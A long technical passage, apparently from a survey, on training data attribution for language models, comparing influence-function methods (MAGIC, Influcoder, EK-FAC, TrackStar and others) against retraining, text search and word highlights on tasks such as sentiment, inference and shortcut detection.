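The backward pass needs the model's state at every training step, but storing them all would take far too much space. The REPLAY algorithm saves only a few checkpoints and re-runs the steps between them to recover the other states as needed (*GUILD*, 2026). *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025), which introduced REPLAY, claims that it works for models with billions of parameters and thousands of training steps.

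MAGIC's derivative is exact, but its estimate of a removal is still a straight-line extrapolation. For the four ratings, it would also predict a movement of −0.75 instead of −1. MAGIC requires a smooth training process, where doubling a small change in weight roughly doubles its effect. Many standard training routines aren't smooth, though developers can often make them so. On an 86-million-parameter model in *MathaMAGICal* (2026), the numbers in the backward pass grew so large that they overflowed. The method worked over windows of 100 training steps, but each result covers only what the model learned within that window.

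MAGIC also fixes the order of the data and the random starting parameters, so it estimates how this particular model would have turned out with different data. Averaging over many random seeds would instead show how such models turn out in general. The estimate for the particular model seems the right one for explaining a single prediction.

### Cheaper rankings in 2026

One backward pass with MAGIC gives the scores of all training examples for one prediction and takes an amount of compute comparable to training. A thousand predictions would need a thousand passes. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) reduce this number in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* by starting a pass from a weighted sum of several test gradients, which returns the same weighted sum of the corresponding influence scores. If two predictions depend on the training data in similar ways, one pass provides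 a lot of information about both.

Two proposed methods, MAGE and SPELL, choose the sums differently. MAGE is designed to recover the scores as accurately as possible, so it concentrates on predictions with large scores. SPELL gives every prediction equal importance and is designed to predict the results of retraining. Both pair each backward pass with a forward pass that measures how much of the result belongs to each prediction. The largest model tested had 92 million parameters, so the savings for a billion-parameter model are still unknown.

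In *Influcoder*, Kachler, Sileo and Denis (2026) instead train a small network to imitate the ranking. They first compute gradient similarities between a sample of training texts and test texts, using only the gradients of a small set of added parameters. Then they train a text encoder so that the similarity between its embeddings of two texts reproduces these scores. After that, scoring a text takes one pass through the encoder and no gradients. A 68-million-parameter encoder imitating a 4-billion-parameter model was 35 times as fast as LoGra, an efficient gradient method, run on the same 4-billion-parameter model, and 18 times as fast as LoGra run on a 1.7-billion-parameter model.

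In a search for toxic examples among 10,000 training texts, the encoder took 126 seconds plus 247 seconds of preparation, compared with 1,373 seconds for plain gradient similarity. The time saved grows with the number of texts, since the preparation happens only once. But Kachler and colleagues acknowledge that the encoder does much worse on kinds of text it wasn't trained on. The scores it imitates also leave out the Hessian, so at best it reproduces gradient similarity. I would use it to narrow down a large dataset rather than to decide which of two examples mattered more.

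### Cost and scale

The methods differ most in which work they can reuse:

| Method | Work done once | Work for each new prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out retraining | n training runs | Run all n models on the input |
| LiSSA | None | Often thousands of Hessian products, then a gradient for every training example |
| Gradient similarity | None | A gradient for every training example |
| EK-FAC | Fit the curvature | A gradient for every training example, shared with other predictions in the batch |
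| TrackStar | Compute and store a compressed gradient for every training example | One gradient, compared with all stored ones |
| MAGIC | Train with saved checkpoints | One backward pass through training |
| Influcoder | Train the encoder and encode every training example | One encoding, compared with all stored ones |

For a single prediction of a small classifier, LiSSA is affordable. For thousands of predictions, the stored gradients of TrackStar soon repay their cost.

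At the largest scale, researchers have had to choose between a bigger model and a more complete search. Grosse and colleagues studied four models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters, and in most experiments they searched at least 10 million sequences of 512 tokens, or about 5 billion tokens. This is only a fraction of the pretraining data, so they probably missed some sequences more influential than those they found. They also analysed the models after pretraining but before the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Chang and colleagues used a smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, but for each of more than 5,000 factual prompts they searched all 160 billion tokens of its training data.

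Searches of the full training set remain rare, even for small models. In 2026, Sindlinger and colleagues trained GPT-2-type models on up to 5.6 billion tokens but scored only a sample of 5 million sentences, because scoring the whole corpus would have taken too much computation.

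## Do influence functions find the training examples that mattered?

The obvious way to test influence scores is to remove high-scoring examples, retrain, and see whether the prediction changes as estimated. Another test is to read those examples and check whether they contain the information needed for the prediction, such as a sentence that states the fact in the model's answer. A method can do well on one test and badly on the other. For example, if 500 training sentences state that Paris is the capital of France, removing any one of them barely changes the prediction, so each should score close to 0 even though it states the fact.

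### Do the estimates match retraining?

Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, studied networks from small ones to ResNet-50, a 50-layer image classifier, on five datasets, none of which contained text. The estimates were fairly accurate in shallow networks but often wrong in very deep and wide ones, and highly imprecise on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Their quality also depended on the network's design, weight decay (a penalty on large parameters during training), random sampling in the calculation, and the choice of test inputs.

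The test itself may also cause a mismatch. In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) consider the reason for the fragility unclear and re-examine how researchers validate influence functions. One difficulty is that two networks trained on the same data make slightly different predictions if they start from different random parameters or see the examples in a different order. Sindlinger and colleagues list this sensitivity among the reasons to doubt leave-one-out retraining as a target.

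If the probability of "negative" varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 0.02, and one review raises it by 0.001, a single retraining run would mostly measure chance. Measuring the effect with a standard error of half its size would require averaging about 3,200 runs with the review and 3,200 without it.

### What the damped estimate describes

A more basic problem is that damped scores describe a small adjustment to the finished model rather than retraining. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) proves this for the Gauss-Newton Hessian, and *Steering by Influence* (2026) calls the damped formula the exact influence for this adjustment.

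In the model that predicts one rating for every film, the two answers can differ by a factor of two. Suppose there are 1,000 ratings with a mean of 3, and one of them is a 6. Training starts from a prediction of 0 and stops at 2, two thirds of the way to the mean, where the loss is lowest. Without the 6, the mean is 2.997 and training would stop at 1.998, so retraining lowers the prediction by 0.002. The influence function uses the gradient at the point where training stopped, which is 2 − 6 = −4, and estimates a fall of 4/1,000 = 0.004, twice the effect of retraining. The estimate does match the effect of adjusting the finished model. If we remove the weight of the 6 while keeping the prediction near 2, the prediction falls by 0.004.

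*Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) therefore checks its estimates for groups of examples against the adjusted model rather than against training with new weights. This is a fair test of the calculation, but a user who wants to know what the model would have predicted without an example needs to know the result of retraining.

### Removing many examples at once

Researchers often remove a group of high-scoring examples, because chance matters less when the effect is larger. But adding up the individual scores can give a poor estimate of the group's effect. For example, among the ratings 1, 2, 3 and 6, the 3 has an influence score of 0 on the mean. Removing the 6 alone lowers the mean by 1, but removing both the 6 and the 3 lowers it by 1.5. Group removal is therefore a better test of whether a ranking finds important examples than of whether each score is accurate.

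Like Han and colleagues before them, Pezeshkpour, Wallace and colleagues ran this test on BERT in *An Empirical Comparison of Instance Attribution Methods for NLP* (2021). They used SST, a set of film-review sentences, and 10,000 examples from MNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another. For each of 50 test inputs, they removed the 50 or 500 highest-scoring training examples, retrained the model, and recorded how the probability of the original prediction changed. One of the methods they compared with influence functions was representation similarity, which compares the numbers the network computes just before its last layer.

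| Basis for removal | SST, 50 removed | SST, 500 removed | MNLI, 50 removed | MNLI, 500 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | −0.028 | −0.021 | −0.039 | −0.029 |
| Influence function | −0.054 | −0.526 | −0.042 | −0.407 |
| Gradient similarity | −0.058 | −0.516 | −0.022 | −0.446 |
| Representation similarity (distance) | −0.028 | −0.540 | −0.102 | −0.266 |

Removing 500 examples had a large effect with every method, so the rankings contain information about what the model learned from. Removing the 50 examples chosen by influence functions had little more effect than removing 50 at random, where results had a standard deviation of about 0.02. Including the Hessian made no consistent difference, and representation similarity was competitive on both datasets. But these influence functions covered only the last layer's parameters, because the calculation became less stable as Pezeshkpour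 and colleagues included more layers. Even with five layers, explaining one prediction took about 5 minutes, compared with less than 0.0001 seconds for representation similarity.

Removal tests on larger models give conflicting results. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how four language models with 1 to 7 billion parameters learn to abstain, or decline to answer questions that have no reliable answer. They used EK-FAC to rank the fine-tuning examples by their estimated influence on 300 such questions. Then they selected 2.5% of the data from either end of the ranking, deleted those examples or doubled their weight, and retrained with the data in the same order. The effects were weak, inconsistent and sometimes opposite to the estimates, and trying other weights didn't help.

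When Luo and colleagues kept the selected questions but rewrote their answers, the models' abstention rate rose or fell as intended, and it changed much more than when they rewrote random examples. They conclude that influence functions can find training examples worth changing even if deleting them has little effect. They also acknowledge that a rewritten answer has a different gradient, so this success doesn't confirm the original influence estimates.

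In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) had more success with deletion. They fine-tuned models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on data in which half the examples contained, for instance, bad medical advice or insecure code. Such training can make a model give harmful answers to unrelated questions too. Removing the highest-scoring examples and retraining made the answers substantially less harmful, as rated by another language model. Training on only the top 10–20% of examples could make the answers more harmful than training on all the data.

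The two results may be compatible. Kowal and colleagues' data consisted of two large, very different halves, so a rough ranking was enough to separate them. Luo and colleagues removed a small part of a dataset that may have contained many other examples teaching the same behaviour.

### Following one example through training

Estimates that follow the training run have come closer to the effects of actually removing examples. Deng and colleagues avoid most of the noise by estimating only how the final loss would change if one example were missing from a single training step and every other step used the same data as before. They found the true changes by retraining and measured their rank correlation with the estimates.

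| Model and learning rate | Formula for plain gradient descent | Formula for AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 0.0001 | 0.372 | 0.734 |
| GPT-2, 0.00001 | 0.480 | 0.842 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, 0.000006 | 0.156 | 0.276 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, 0.0000005 | 0.330 | 0.665 |

All these models were trained with the AdamW optimizer, so a large part of the error came from using a formula for the wrong optimizer. In a small image classifier, most of the remaining error came from the straight-line approximation. This error grows with the learning rate and the number of training steps left. Deng and colleagues also derived a measure of the error that needs no retraining. Its rank correlation with the true error was 0.83 to 0.89, so a user could tell which estimates to distrust.

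These are good results for GPT-2, but a correlation of 0.276 is too low to trust the ranking of individual examples. The tests cover only fine-tuning and continued training, not pretraining a large model from scratch.

### Do the top examples share the right property?

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* that influence functions perform poorly in most settings. Most of their evidence concerns what the top-scoring training examples contain. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Mistral on a mixture of harmless instructions and 20 harmful requests with harmful answers. They then checked whether the top-scoring example for a new harmful answer was one of those 20.

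The harmful examples clearly mattered as a group. Llama 2 gave harmful answers to 91% of new harmful requests after training on only the harmful examples, and to 0.5% after training on only harmless ones. Two other tasks used ten kinds of grammatical transformation and ten kinds of arithmetic problem, respectively, and the top example should have been of the same kind as the test input. The percentages below are for Llama 2. DataInf is another method that approximates the Hessian.

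| Method | Harmful, 50% of data | Harmful, 8% of data | Grammar | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient similarity | 95.0 | 0.1 | 14.0 | 98.0 |
| LiSSA | 95.0 | 0.3 | 15.0 | 98.0 |
| DataInf | 92.5 | 7.3 | 39.0 | 99.0 |
| Representation similarity | 97.5 | 97.7 | 100 | 100 |

Random choice would find a harmful example 8% of the time in the second column, so 0.3% can't be the result of noise alone. LiSSA systematically ranked harmless examples above harmful ones, possibly because of the size of their gradients. Pezeshkpour and colleagues found that the same high-loss examples tend to dominate the lists for many different predictions unless one scales all gradients to the same length. In Mistral, representation similarity put a harmful example first 96% of the time, but only 16.1% of its top 20 were harmful.

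Li, Zhao and colleagues offer several explanations for the failures. One is that damping can reduce the calculation to gradient similarity, which fits the nearly identical results for LiSSA and gradient similarity. Another is that it is hard to tell when fine-tuning has converged, and the scores changed erratically during training.

Their third explanation is that changes in parameters don't reflect changes in behaviour. Training on harmless or harmful examples moved the parameters by the same distance, 0.13, but only the harmful ones had much effect on the answers. This objection is weaker because an influence score multiplies the change in parameters by the gradient of the test loss, so two changes of the same size can have very different scores.

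### Training without a piece of grammar

For pretraining, Sindlinger and colleagues designed a more careful test of content. They trained GPT-2-type models from scratch on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens of public-domain and openly licensed text. For each of four grammatical phenomena, they proceeded as follows:

1. Use a parser, a program that analyses sentence structure, to find the training sentences that contain the phenomenon.
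2. Train one model on all the text and another on the text without those sentences.
3. Test both on pairs of sentences that differ only in the phenomenon, such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself". Keep the pairs where only the first model gives the correct sentence the higher probability.
4. Score 5 million training sentences for each remaining pair, and count how many of the top ten contain the phenomenon.

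The scores are contrastive. Each is a training sentence's influence on the correct test sentence minus its influence on the incorrect one, which largely cancels out what the two have in common. The results for the models trained on 5.6 billion tokens were:

| Correct (and incorrect) sentence | Accuracy, all text | Accuracy, filtered text | Phenomenon in top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| "There are few (all) cars" | 98.1% | 91.3% | up to 86% |
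| "Which girls ran?" ("Which ran girls?") | 58.7% | 44.5% | at most 51% |
| "I'm not playing (I'm playing) anymore" | 86.0% | 54.0% | at most 51% |
| "The boy hurt himself (herself)" | 75.0% | 49.9% | about 30% |

K-FAC did best on all four phenomena, and gradient similarity did worst overall. A better approximation of the Hessian therefore helped here, unlike in the fine-tuning tests on Llama 2.

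Most of the other top sentences were also related to the phenomenon. For instance, "The boy hurt his knee" doesn't contain "himself", but it links "boy" to a masculine word, which could help the model prefer "himself" over "herself". For words such as "anymore", which normally need a negation, about 30% of the supporting sentences that contained the phenomenon used a different word from the test sentence, such as "ever".

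For "anymore" and "himself", scores for the correct sentence alone were not enough to find the phenomenon. A user explaining a single prediction must therefore choose a suitable alternative to compare it with, as with contrastive word highlights. This is easy when the test supplies a matching incorrect sentence, but harder for a paragraph written by a chatbot.

### Why do so few influential sentences state the fact?

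Sindlinger and colleagues repeated the experiment with facts, such as "Warsaw is the capital of Poland", and added a model trained on 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia. They considered only facts whose two entities occurred together at least ten times in the training text, and counted a model as knowing a fact only if it ranked the correct answer first in three different phrasings. To remove a fact, they deleted every sentence they could find that mentioned both entities. If one of the entities was fairly rare, they also deleted sentences that mentioned only that entity.

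For the model trained on the original text, at most 35% of the top ten sentences mentioned both entities, compared with at most 26% for the Wikipedia model. With K-FAC, 19% of the Wikipedia model's top sentences mentioned both entities and 66% mentioned only one. For the capital of France, such a sentence might mention Paris but not France.

A sentence that mentions only Paris may still have influenced the answer by making "Paris" more probable wherever a city name would fit, possibly enough to move it ahead of "Lyon". The model can also learn what kind of word should follow "the capital of" from a sentence about the capital of Germany. When many sentences state the same fact, each one may contribute less than a sentence from which the model learns something rarer.

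The filtering results support this to some extent. The Wikipedia model got about 660 of the selected facts right, and the filtered model still got about 400 of those right. The filter probably missed some sentences, such as those that used an unusual name for a country, but the model also seems to get many facts right from indirect evidence.

The top-ten figures cover only the 261 facts that the filtered model lost, for which the deleted sentences were necessary as a group. Some of those sentences contained only a single entity and didn't count as hits, so the figures may understate how often the method found text that the model needed.

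Some indirect examples may also have ranked highly because of how the gradients were scaled. For the Wikipedia model, 22% of the top sentences had no verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues attribute this to scaling every gradient to the same length, which gives a single mention in a very short text more weight. They retrained without the sentences that state the facts, but not without the sentences that scored highest, so the experiment doesn't show which indirect examples mattered and which ranked highly because of the scaling.

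### Would a text search do better?

BM25 is a standard search formula that, like TF-IDF, ranks texts by the words they share with a query and uses no information about the model. In Sindlinger and colleagues' tests, all of BM25's top ten texts for "himself" and similar words contained the phenomenon being tested, compared with about 30% for the best influence method. BM25 did as well as influence functions on word order in questions and worse on everything else. On facts, the contrastive scores put it at a disadvantage, because the difference between "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Germany" leaves only the country names to search for. It did much better when it searched for the correct sentence alone.

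Earlier comparisons also favoured text search for facts. Chang and colleagues compared TrackStar with BM25, Gecko (a neural network that represents texts with similar meanings by similar numbers) and an older gradient method. According to Sindlinger and colleagues, BM25 was better than TrackStar at finding passages that state the fact. They also report the results of *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024), which applied EK-FAC to models with 7 and 35 billion parameters. A document supporting the fact was among the 500 most influential in only 30–55% of cases.

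Researchers disagree about whether such results count as failures. Li, Zhao and colleagues treat examples from the same category as the correct ones to find, so they read a mismatch as evidence against influence functions. Sindlinger and colleagues mainly measure whether the examples have a particular property, but also accept indirect evidence as relevant. Ruis and colleagues' title suggests another reason for such mismatches. If models reason with procedures they learned in training, a text that shows how to do a calculation could be influential without containing the answer.

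Finding supporting text and finding influential text are better seen as separate tasks. BM25 returns the same passages for every model, including one that never trained on them, so its success at finding supporting text can't show that the text caused a prediction. It is the better tool for finding a source to check an answer against, but explaining why a model gave that answer requires evidence about that particular model.

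The tasks still overlap. If removing certain sentences makes a model lose an ability, a method that never ranks any of them highly probably misses something important. Representation similarity falls between the two, because it uses the model's own computation. Pezeshkpour and colleagues included it while noting that there is "no guarantee" that similar examples are influential. Representation similarity found examples of a known shortcut more often than their basic influence function did. When BERT wrongly predicted that one sentence followed from another because the two shared many words, the average word overlap in the top training example was 0.56 for representation similarity, 0.43 for the influence function and 0.40 for random choice. Scaling the gradients to equal length raised the influence function's figure to 0.55.

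### Do the methods choose the same examples?

*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods on seven fine-tuned models and five tasks. The methods fall into four families, based on gradients, the model's internal states, a separate text-embedding model, or shared words. Their rankings of training examples agreed moderately within families and little between them. How much the families agreed with each other depended on the task but was stable across models.

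Schoenegger and Roth also tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two random training examples another method would rank higher. They suggest that agreement on such pairs, rather than on the whole ranking, may explain why different methods often do equally well in tasks such as selecting training data. Such agreement is less reassuring when explaining a single prediction, because a user reads a few examples from the top of the list.

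Even computational shortcuts that have little effect on average performance can change how influence functions rank the training data. In a small check by Sindlinger and colleagues, K-FAC and EK-FAC produced nearly the same ranking, with rank correlations of at least 0.97. But when they compressed the gradients of the predictions, as Grosse and colleagues had done, instead of those of the training sentences, the correlations with the other versions fell to between 0.20 and 0.75. The share of relevant sentences in the top ten was still at most 6 points below the best version's.

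### Asking about a concept instead of an answer

Some irrelevant examples may result from choosing to explain the loss on a whole answer, rather than from the method itself. That loss depends on every token, including incidental ones. Kowal and colleagues give the example of a model that answered a question about revenge with violent advice and also mentioned identity checks and privacy. Standard influence functions linked the answer to training data about legal terms, tax relief and cooking.

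Concept Influence replaces the answer's loss with a measure of how strongly a concept is present. Let a(x) be the list of numbers the model computes for the text x at one layer, and let v be a direction in those numbers that stands for a concept such as "evil". The method substitutes the gradient of v · a(x) for the gradient of the test loss in the standard formula and changes nothing else. For the revenge question, it pointed to training data about oppression, conspiracy theories and crime.

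In the filtering tests, Concept Influence did better than standard influence functions on all four datasets. It took about as long, at 1,170 seconds for 1,000 examples compared with 1,161. A much simpler version, Vector Filter, scores each training text z as v · a(z), without gradients. It took 57 seconds, but it sometimes failed to find the harmful examples when the training data was very different from the test questions, as with mistakes in school maths problems.

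On a real set of conversations, Vector Filter did best. Training on all of the data raised a model's score for following instructions from 38 to 67, but also raised its "evil" score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on the 5% of examples that Vector Filter rated safest gave the same instruction-following score and an evil score of 0.8.

Concept-based scores help a developer find which training data caused a model's unwanted behavior. They don't fully explain why the model gave a particular answer, because they are designed to ignore the parts of the answer unrelated to the concept. If a user wants to know why the model mentioned identity checks, the training data on legal terms may be what they need to see.

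## Do word highlights and influential training examples tell the same story?

Suppose a classifier labels a review as negative because of the word "wooden". A good highlighting method should mark "wooden", and a good influence method should probably find training reviews that contain it. Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov tested this expectation on BERT in *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions*, to their knowledge the first comparison of the two kinds of explanation in NLP. The explanations mostly agreed when BERT classified the sentiment of a sentence, but they conflicted when it predicted whether one sentence follows from another.

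### The two tasks

For each task, Han and colleagues trained BERT on 10,000 examples, adjusting only its last four layers and the output layer. For sentiment, they used film-review sentences from SST and explained 50 predictions. For inference, they used MNLI, where the model decides whether a first sentence, the premise, entails a second, the hypothesis. Accuracy on held-out examples was 89.6% for sentiment and 84.6% for inference.

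They explained inference predictions on 30 examples from HANS, a dataset that McCoy and colleagues designed in 2019 to expose models that treat shared words as a sign of entailment. Every word in a HANS hypothesis also appears in its premise, but only half of the hypotheses follow from their premises. A model that uses this shortcut will wrongly conclude, for example, that "The manager encouraged the secretary" entails "The secretary encouraged the manager".

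The highlights show signed gradient-times-input scores, so a positive score means that a word supports the predicted label. Computing the influence scores with LiSSA took about 10 minutes per prediction.

To check the influence scores, Han and colleagues removed 10% of the training examples, retrained BERT and measured how its confidence in its predictions changed. They repeated this with five random seeds. The changes are in percentage points:

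| Examples removed | Sentiment | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| Most supporting | −6.00 | −11.62 |
| Most opposing | +0.17 | +2.01 |
| Scores closest to zero | −1.30 | +1.01 |
| Random | −1.67 | +0.13 |

The supporting examples clearly mattered in both tasks. The evidence for the opposing examples is weaker because the figure of 2.01 has a margin of ±1.44. Removing 1,000 examples at once is also a coarse test, and later tests found much weaker effects for small groups of examples.

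### Do the highlighted words lead to the same examples?

In their first consistency test, Han and colleagues picked the words with the highest, median and lowest highlight scores in each test input. For each word, they averaged the influence scores of the training examples that contained it and whose label matched BERT's prediction. In the sentiment task, examples containing the highest-scoring word generally had higher average influence than those containing the other two, but the trend was the opposite in the inference task.

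In the second test, they deleted one of these words from the test input and computed the influence scores again. If a word is important for the prediction, deleting it should change which training examples are influential. The table shows how much of the top 0.1%, or ten training examples, stayed the same:

| Deleted word | Sentiment | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| Most positive | 65.2% | 46.0% |
| Median | 84.2% | 79.3% |
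| Most negative | 75.6% | 33.0% |

Han and colleagues expected deleting the most positive word to change the list of influential training examples most, because without it the model should be less sure of its prediction and might change it. This happened for sentiment analysis. For natural language inference, deleting the most negative word changed the list more, although this should only have made the model more confident. The same pattern held for the top 1% of examples.

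The two methods partly agree. In both tasks, deleting the word with the median highlight score changed the list of influential examples least, so words with extreme scores had larger effects on the list. For inference, the mismatch was in the sign of the highlights.

This may be a weakness of gradient times input rather than of highlights in general. In Bastings and colleagues' tests on BERT, gradient times input found planted tokens much less reliably than the L2 norm of the gradient, which has no sign. The test data may matter too. The sentiment examples resembled BERT's training data, but the inference examples came from HANS, whose sentences are artificial. With 30 examples and one highlighting method, the experiment can't separate these causes.

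There is also good reason to expect less agreement on inference. "Wooden" means much the same in every film review, so a training review that contains the word can help the model classify another review that uses it. In inference, a word often matters because it appears in both sentences. An influential training pair may also repeat a word across its two sentences, but not the same word as the test pair.

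### The manager and the secretary

Han and colleagues illustrate this with a HANS example that BERT classified correctly. The premise is "The manager was encouraged by the secretary" and the hypothesis is "The secretary encouraged the manager". These are some of the most influential training examples:

| Premise | Hypothesis | Label | Effect on the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Because you're having fun. | Because you're having fun. | Entailed | Supports |
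| Inverse price caps. | Inward caps on price. | Entailed | Supports |
| Do it now, think 'bout it later. | Don't think about it now, just do it. | Entailed | Supports |
| H'm, yes, that might be, said John. | Yes, that might be the case, said John. | Not entailed | Opposes |

None of these training examples is about managers or secretaries, but in each pair the two sentences share many words. In the third pair, the hypothesis also reverses the order of the premise, as in the test example. BERT may therefore have given the right answer because of the shared words, without understanding the passive. Highlights on the test sentences could hardly reveal this, because they score each word separately.

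Han and colleagues measured the word overlap between the premise and hypothesis of each training example. Kowal and colleagues cite this work as evidence that influential examples often share words with the test input, but a training example whose premise and hypothesis overlap may have no words in common with the test input.

### Measuring the shortcut for one prediction

McCoy and colleagues had inferred the shortcut from totals: four models predicted entailment far too often on HANS. This shows a general tendency, but not whether a model used the shortcut for a given example. Han and colleagues therefore fitted a curve for each test example that relates a training example's influence score I to the word overlap between its two sentences:

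overlap ≈ a + bI + cI²

If c is positive, overlap is high among both the strongly supporting and the strongly opposing training examples. The average c was about 0.0033 for HANS examples and 0.00065 for 50 ordinary MNLI examples. Han and colleagues measured I in standard deviations, so for a training example 10 standard deviations from the mean, the squared term adds 0.33 to the overlap in the HANS case and 0.065 in the MNLI case. They conclude that BERT relied less on overlap for ordinary examples.

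The HANS figure was nearly identical whether BERT predicted entailment (0.00328) or non-entailment (0.00330). On this measure, BERT responded to the overlap even when its prediction contradicted the shortcut.

They also tested two shortcuts against each other. In MNLI, a negation often goes with the label "not entailed". They took the HANS pairs with the label "entailed" and negated the hypothesis, so that "the lawyers saw the professor" became "the lawyers did not see the professor". This changed which kind of training example mattered, as the coefficient for overlap fell from 0.00305 to 0.00053 and a similar coefficient for negation rose from −0.00113 to 0.00027.

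Han and colleagues warn that a pattern in the influential examples is necessary but not sufficient evidence that the model used that pattern. The examples may have several things in common. If pairs with high overlap also tend to be short, for instance, the model may be responding to their length. Replacing "encouraged" with a synonym in one of the two sentences would be a more direct test.

### Highlighting words inside the training examples

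A list of influential reviews leaves the user to guess what made each of them influential. Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*, proposed highlighting the words responsible. They call this training-feature attribution. One version takes the influence score of a training example and computes its gradient with respect to that example's own words:

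∇_x I(z_test, x, y)

Here x contains the embeddings of the training text and y is its label. Averaging each token's derivatives gives one score per token. Koh and Liang had already used this gradient to attack models, by estimating how a small change to a training input would affect a prediction.

A small linear model shows what the gradient measures. Suppose the score for "negative" is 0.6 if a review contains "dull", plus 0.3 if it contains the rating "2/10". The model was trained to give negative reviews a score of 1, with half the squared error as its loss. We want to explain why it labels the review "dull plot" as negative, with a score of 0.6. One of the training reviews is "dull 2/10", which has a score of 0.9. With gradient similarity, its influence score is the product of the two errors and the number of shared words:

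I = (0.6 − 1) × (0.9 − 1) × 1 = 0.04

The gradient of I is −0.12 for "2/10" and −0.20 for "dull". The rating gets a highlight although the review being explained contains no rating. The rating's score is negative because it explains part of the label that "dull" would otherwise explain. Without "2/10", the training review would have an error of −0.4 instead of −0.1, and its influence would rise to 0.16.

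For "dull", the gradient wrongly implies that deleting the word from the training review would raise the influence to 0.24. The influence would be 0, because the two reviews would then have no words in common. Highlights inside training examples can therefore mislead about the effect of large changes, just as highlights in the input can.

### Does the combination find known shortcuts?

Pezeshkpour and colleagues tried several combinations of example ranking and word highlighting on BERT. They ranked the training examples by either representation similarity or relative influence, a variant of influence functions designed to keep high-loss examples from dominating the list. They highlighted words using gradients or integrated gradients. They also tried a simple classifier that learns which words distinguish the most influential examples from the least influential.

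The first test used 100 IMDB film reviews containing a rating such as "8/10". Changing a rating of r to 10 − r changed 34% of BERT's predictions, which shows that BERT did use the ratings. A method succeeded if a number from 1 to 10 was among its top five words. For the combined methods, the top five were the words that most often ranked first within the training examples at either end of the influence ranking.

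The second test used 1,000 HANS examples with full word overlap and looked at cases where BERT wrongly predicted entailment. Here a method succeeded if the top word in a training example appeared in both of its sentences. The results are success rates in percent:

| Method | IMDB ratings | HANS overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 1.7 | 16.7 |
| Input highlights, gradient | 64.0 | not applicable |
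| Input highlights, integrated gradients | 78.0 | not applicable |
| Relative influence with gradient | 98.0 | 37.9 |
| Relative influence with integrated gradients | 78.0 | 39.5 |
| Representation similarity with gradient | 84.0 | 71.6 |
| Representation similarity with integrated gradients | 53.0 | 80.9 |

Representation similarity with the word classifier reached 99.0% on IMDB. But one combination did worse than either kind of input highlight. The best combination for IMDB also differed from the best for HANS, so a user looking for an unknown shortcut wouldn't know which to choose.

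The HANS results are also hard to attribute to the highlights alone, because representation similarity tends to retrieve pairs of sentences that share many words. In such pairs, even a randomly chosen word would often appear in both sentences.

### Shortcuts that nobody had reported

Pezeshkpour and colleagues also looked for new shortcuts. They trained BERT on tweets labelled as hate speech, offensive or harmless, because earlier work had found that such classifiers give higher toxicity scores to tweets in African-American English. They noticed nothing unusual when they read the influential tweets. On misclassified tweets, ordinary highlights fell on words and symbols such as "you", "@" and "the". The combined method highlighted "@", "white", "trash", "!", "you" and "is".

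Masking these words showed that the classifier used them. Masking "white" changed 33.3% of predictions, "you" 13.6% and "!" 7.6%, compared with an average of 1.8% for a random word. Some of these words may be legitimate evidence, since "white trash" is an insult. Ordinary highlights also included words that affected predictions, such as "the", which changed 12.7% of them when masked.

The other case was BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions that each come with a Wikipedia passage. For the question "Is veterinary science the same as veterinary medicine?", the most influential training example asked whether a kind of basil was the same as sweet basil. The subjects are unrelated, but both questions ask whether one thing is the same as another. Pezeshkpour and colleagues then reworded every test question of this form. Asking whether X and Y are the same changed 10% of the model's answers, though it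 should have changed none. When the question became whether X is different from Y, every answer should have changed, but only 23% did.

The rewording test is convincing evidence that the model responds to the form of the question without properly tracking its meaning. The idea for the test came from the influential example, but the finding doesn't depend on whether that example's influence score was accurate. Because these methods are often inaccurate, using them to get ideas for tests seems sensible.

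### Nine students look for a shortcut

Pezeshkpour and colleagues also asked nine graduate students in NLP and machine learning to find shortcuts that they had planted in film reviews. There were three kinds:

- They inserted one of six neutral adjectives, such as "cinematic" or "mysterious", into positive reviews.
- They replaced names in positive reviews with one of six common first names.
- They left male pronouns only in positive reviews and female pronouns only in negative ones.

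Each student did three tasks, with a different kind of shortcut and a different kind of explanation each time. In each task, the student saw explanations for ten reviews that the model had misclassified and could also test the model on new text. The averages were:

| Explanation | Shortcut identified | Queries to the model | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influential training examples | 3.7% | 6.4 | 8.0 |
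| Highlights on the input | 31.6% | 22.1 | 8.2 |
| Highlights inside influential examples | 47.0% | 28.6 | 10.1 |

Students who saw only influential examples mostly gave up early. The examples were whole film reviews, which are long, and nothing in them marks an inserted adjective as important. This is a serious practical problem for influence functions, because even a perfect ranking is of little use if people can't see what the examples have in common.

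The advantage of the combined method over ordinary highlights is less certain. Each average comes from nine sessions, and Pezeshkpour and colleagues report no margins of error. They paired shortcuts with explanations at random, and with so few sessions, one method may have received easier shortcuts. Students also spent about two more minutes with the combined method.

All the planted shortcuts were single words, which are easy to show with highlights. A shortcut such as word overlap would probably be harder to recognize from highlights, and whole training examples might work better. Even with the combined method, students failed more often than they succeeded, and they knew there was a shortcut to find, which a developer usually doesn't. Pezeshkpour and colleagues note that the method also needs test examples on which the shortcut causes trouble, and these may be hard to collect.

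### When the clue is missing from the input

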